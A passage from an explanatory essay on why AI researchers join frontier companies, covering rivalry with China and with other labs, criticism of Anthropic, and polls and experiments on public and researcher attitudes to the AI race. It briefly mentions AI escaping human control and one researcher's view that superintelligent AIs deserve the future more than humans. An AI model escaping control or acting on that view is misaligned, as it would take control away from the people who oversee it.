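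This is the familiar excuse that someone else will build it anyway, but Liu also believes that the best AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He therefore has a goal to work toward as well as an excuse. His distrust mirrors what Coxon heard at Anthropic, and researchers at each company keep going partly because they distrust the people at the other. Liu's post went viral in China, though he doesn't mention defending the Chinese nation in it, and he names American companies rather than the American government.

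Some people have motives that don't involve a rival. The journalist Jasmine Sun attends the AI industry's parties and conferences and talks to researchers off the record. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described one man who worried more about humans staying in charge than about them losing control, because he thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more. Sun doesn't think this view is common. Someone who held it would have good reason to give outsiders a more acceptable motive, such as protecting democracy.

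### What the speakers leave out

| Person | Position | Rival named in the remarks above |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic | OpenAI and China |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Left Anthropic | OpenAI, other companies and China |
| Jeff Wu | Left OpenAI, then Anthropic | OpenAI and China |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI | None |
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | None |
| Samuel Marks | Works at Anthropic | "Less responsible" competitors |
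| Christian Ryan | Works at Anthropic | None |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | China |
| Liu Shengyu | Works at DeepSeek | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Three of the four people who name China had left Anthropic and were describing how others there think. Researchers who work on AI because of China may not be rare, though, since people who have stopped believing in that reason may be more likely to write a public letter about it than people who still accept it. Most of the names also come from one company, whose chief executive talks about China unusually often. Engineers at Google or Meta may think differently.

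Some former employees have also had to choose between money and the freedom to speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company would let him keep the shares he had already earned only if he promised not to criticise it. He refused, but eventually kept the shares. Others may have signed, so former employees who stay silent are not necessarily content with the company.

Current employees may be careful about what they say even without such an agreement. Before the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on Claude's character, he wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), a post about AI companies and the people concerned with safety who work at them. He says in it that he showed the post to the communications staff of both his old and new employers, but that he was speaking only for himself. He was open about this, and the staff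 may not have changed anything. But a researcher who knows that an employer will read a post before it is published may choose softer words from the start.

People's reasons for leaving can also be hard to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in a letter that the "world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Global News reports that he planned to study poetry. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he says that he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter. The letter suggests that something at work troubled him, but a reader can't tell whether competition with China, or with anyone else, had anything to do with it.

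Leaving is socially difficult too. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nothing now and asking who would protect him. In the interviews, leaving was also compared to giving up one's nationality. People may stay at a frontier company partly because their friends and standing are there. That is a kind of loyalty, but to a company rather than a country, and hardly anyone would give it as the main reason for building something that might kill everyone.

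### Calling a company unsafe

The clearest recent attempt to stigmatise a frontier company came from outside the leading AI companies. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They said the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

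The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Nobel laureates in physics and economics, and three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Max Tegmark, who had attacked the entente strategy in 2024, also signed. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

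The signers had very different complaints. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement, is very unlikely to think that frontier AI work is shameful in itself. They all objected to one company's claim that its own power was good for the world. So the statement is good evidence that a company can get a bad reputation among prominent academics, but much weaker evidence that building frontier AI carries a professional stigma.

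The statement also came from fairly distant critics. None of the initial signers listed a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, though they included Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, and an xAI co-founder who had left. Unlike the physicists who boycotted Star Wars, the signers didn't promise to refuse money or work. The statement doesn't seem to have deterred investors, since the share sale raised a record amount of more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

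The signers didn't mention China, so they neither denied the threat nor accepted it as a possible excuse for the company. This again counts against the prediction that objectors will concentrate on disputing the threat. The rivalry argument shows at most that some democracy should lead, and OpenAI or Google could lead on America's behalf. A defender who says that a weaker Anthropic would help Beijing therefore also has to argue that its American competitors would be worse, if the aim is to justify Anthropic's own place at the front. Eight days after the statement, Zarkesh wrote his letter to ask his former colleagues whether they still believed those competitors would be worse.

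## What surveys and experiments have measured

Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh could describe how people at Anthropic talk about China, but not how many of them think that way. No one seems to have surveyed employees of frontier companies about whether competition with China is a reason they do the work. The closest evidence comes from surveys about military projects, AI in general and the job market.

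### AI professionals

In spring 2020, two years after the Project Maven protest, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed people with AI skills at American companies about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38 percent felt positive about such work, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Only 160 of about 4,000 people replied, and they may have differed from those who didn't. But CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the results with a second survey, which also found most technology professionals willing to do such work.

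The reasons respondents gave depended on how CSET asked. When they answered in their own words, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for their country. When they chose from a list, they picked interesting problems most often, and just under half picked civic duty. People who disliked military work picked civic duty about as often as people who liked it, though both groups were small, so a person can feel some duty to help and still not want the job.

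CSET also asked what would make people more willing to do military work. Among those already positive about it, 40 percent (about 21 of 53) chose a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9 percent (3 of 33) of those who were negative. A foreign threat seems to encourage mostly people who were already willing. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the question didn't name China.

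Few respondents chose bad reactions from peers as an important drawback, either because they expected little disapproval or because they didn't much mind it. Respondents trusted the Chinese government least to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the American military to do so. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers found similar levels of trust. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed their colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected less to other military uses, particularly logistics.

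Both surveys predate ChatGPT and most of the talk about racing China to superintelligence, and little has replaced them. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found limited research, beyond individual cases, on how ethical concerns affect AI companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon, and it still relied on CSET's survey.

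*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 researchers' replies to the largest recent survey, conducted in June and July 2024. More than three-quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations. When the researchers named the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 0.2 percent of the 3,718 answers, or roughly seven, were about geopolitics. The paper's example for this category is a fear that AI will lead to a new cold war, which is a worry about the race itself rather than about losing it.

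Researchers could name only one worry, so some may also have been quite concerned about China. But if a Chinese victory were their main worry, more than seven would probably have named it. They were also much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for AI in health care and education.

Two other answers are relevant to the excuse that someone else will build advanced AI anyway. About half of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable, and they were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. That fits the idea that believing AGI is inevitable makes people more comfortable with speed, though people who are excited about AGI may also find it easier to believe in. Two-thirds of all the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, so it seems few of them would accept "somebody would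 have built it" as a complete defence.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Of the six considerations listed, pay ranked highest and ethical concerns ranked last. Some justified taking a job by saying that the company would otherwise just hire someone else. Others were proud of the idea of military work, and one wrote that it "would feel patriotic, satisfying, and fulfilling". Such views were more common among the Americans.

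The survey also compared students' own views with their guesses about the rest of their field. Among the 90 who had graduated recently or were in their final year, 30 percent were concerned about the military using their work, but they thought only 17 percent of their field felt the same. If that guess was too low, researchers who worry about military AI may keep quiet because they think their view is unusual. But the guess could be right, because people who care about ethics are more likely to answer an unpaid survey like this one, so the true figure may be below 30 percent.

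### The public

Americans want their country to lead in AI, but polls differ on how strongly. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 adults considered American leadership important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important in June 2026.

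Most of that gap comes from the wording. RAND asked for a score from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest", and counted every score of 6 or more. Pew offered phrases instead of numbers. Adding the 34 percent of its respondents who chose "somewhat important" raises Pew's figure from 43 to 77 percent. Counting only scores of 10 lowers RAND's figure to 37 percent, which is fairly close to Pew's 43 percent.

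Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought America was, and a third weren't sure. But Anthropic and most analysts say America's best models are ahead of China's.

Among adults under 30, 26 percent thought American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those aged 65 or over. An appeal to national leadership might therefore impress younger people less than older people. But men cared more about leading than women did, and graduates cared more than people without degrees, and the AI industry has many men and many graduates.

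Wanting to lead is easy when it costs nothing. Several polls have asked people to choose between speed and caution:

| Poll | What caution might cost, or what people considered first | Prefer caution | Prefer speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Harris poll reported by Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development* | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
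| America's New Majority Project, 2024 or earlier | China becoming the world leader in AI | 50% | 33% |

The Harris and Fox News results are almost the same, although only the Fox question mentioned China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll that tested the tradeoff more directly. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China, and a majority chose the rules. Voters would also like to keep the lead if they can have both. In an earlier poll by the same company, a majority supported keeping it and slowing China down.

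Polls sponsored by interest groups have found similar preferences. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by a campaign of artists and musicians who feel threatened by AI. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) measured opinion on a proposed ban on state AI laws, which its supporters had defended by pointing to China. These sponsors had a stake in the results, but Fox News and Gallup, which had much less at stake, found much the same thing.

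China affects people's answers more when the question is about weapons. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in which 39 percent supported developing AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was building them.

A supporter of racing could fairly say that this is the better comparison. Most of these polls use the terms "AI" or "the lead", which respondents might take to mean better chatbots and more customers. None of them includes a question about whether America should slow down if China would then build a superintelligence that could dominate every other country. People who believed they faced that choice might answer as they did about weapons. They might also want nobody to build it. TIME reported in 2024 that in a poll by the AI Policy Institute,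 75 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans wanted American policy to stop AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes message tests in which some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, and they used the rivalry with China as a reason to negotiate. The tests were discussions with small groups, so they can't show how common this view is.

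A survey in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found the highest support for AI regulation in China, Britain and the United States. People in all three preferred to give authority over AI to governments rather than companies. This is weak evidence about whether Beijing would sign an agreement to limit AI, since the Chinese government doesn't have to follow public opinion, and some people there may be wary of criticising it in a survey.

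### What happens when people read about the race

Polls with different questions often reach different people at different times, which makes their results hard to compare. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning messages at random, so that the groups differ only in what they read.

Only one such experiment on the race with China seems to have been published, and it dates from 2018. The research group GovAI describes it in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Every participant first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages:

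- America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements: that America should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist message barely changed either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, while Hawking's warning about the same danger had no clear effect.

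The failure of the nationalist message is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison group had also just read about an arms race. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding an argument once people have heard about a race, not the effect of hearing about the race itself. The effect of Musk's warning also needs to be replicated, since it was the only clear result among six comparisons.

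America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI policy twice, before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent. That 14-point rise is the same as in Gallup's question about weapons, but it may overstate the effect of the argument itself, because some people may have changed their answers after guessing what the pollster was testing. Even after considering the threat, half wanted limits on AI development.

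Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed about 6,200 Americans quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. A statement by the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, that America must do "everything we can to help our companies win" got 35 percent agreement and 21 percent disagreement. For the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is "a moral obligation", 32 percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment".

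Andreessen's quotation didn't mention China, so it doesn't test the rivalry argument, but it suggests that calling AI work a duty is not enough to persuade most people. Toscano and Stone's institute campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, though the quotations were the speakers' own words.

Critics who warn of human extinction have trouble persuading the public too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children were the most likely to move people to act. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This may be one reason the extinction argument, common among AI researchers, is much rarer in election campaigns.

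The best experiment on researchers themselves is in CSET's 2020 survey. CSET randomly assigned each respondent one of several hypothetical Defense Department contracts and asked whether they would work on it. Of those assigned an American disaster-relief project, 86 percent said yes, compared with 42 percent of those assigned a project to help American soldiers in combat. Each group had only about 20 people, but a 44-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

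However, the two contracts also involved different work. One used machine learning to predict extreme weather, and the other put augmented-reality headsets on soldiers, so people may have objected to the headsets themselves and not to the purpose. A study would have to compare contracts for the same work to isolate the effect of purpose.

### An experiment on blame

No study seems to have tested the prediction, made in an earlier section, that the rivalry argument changes how much people blame AI researchers. Such an experiment would not be hard to design.

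Each participant would read that Ruth, the hypothetical university researcher, has accepted the frontier company's offer even though she sees a 10 percent chance that its models will one day escape human control. Only her stated reason would vary, at random:

1. She wants to keep democracies ahead of China.
2. She wants her company to stay ahead in the market.
3. She wants to keep the lead from a less responsible American company.
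4. She gives no reason.

The third version matters because former Anthropic employees describe distrust of OpenAI as well as of China. If it reduced blame as much as the first, patriotism would have little to do with the effect. The fourth version, in which she gives no reason, provides a baseline. Suppose participants blame her 5 out of 10 when she gives no reason, 5 when she mentions China and 7 when she mentions the market. Without the baseline, mentioning China would appear to reduce blame, when it actually had no effect and mentioning the market increased it.

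Participants would also say how much they would blame her for turning the job down. If the argument about China lowered blame for accepting but left blame for refusing near zero, participants would be treating it as an excuse. If it raised blame for refusing, they would be treating the job as a duty. They would also say whether they would write a paper with her and what they think most of their colleagues would say. Their guesses about colleagues would show whether AI researchers misjudge one another, as the computer science students may have done.

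The participants should be her peers, because a former colleague's contempt probably hurts more than a stranger's. University researchers, safety researchers and employees of frontier companies should count as separate groups, since they may judge her very differently. A week beforehand, participants would estimate how likely it is that AI will escape control and that China is racing to superintelligence. If purpose matters less to people who expect a catastrophe, the China version should change their answers very little.

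About 400 people per version would usually be enough to detect a fairly small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary). Four versions would need 1,600 replies. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4,260 usable replies from nearly 100,000 invitations, so at the same rate 1,600 replies would take about 37,000 invitations. That is feasible for university researchers. Frontier companies employ far fewer people, so a study of their staff could probably detect only a large effect, and would work much better with the companies' help.

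How people blame an imaginary person in a survey may not predict how they treat a real colleague. The researchers could add a choice with consequences, such as asking participants which of several real speakers to invite to a workshop, and vary how the invitation describes each speaker's reasons for doing the work. They could also run the experiment in China, using a scenario about a researcher who joins DeepSeek to keep China from falling behind America.
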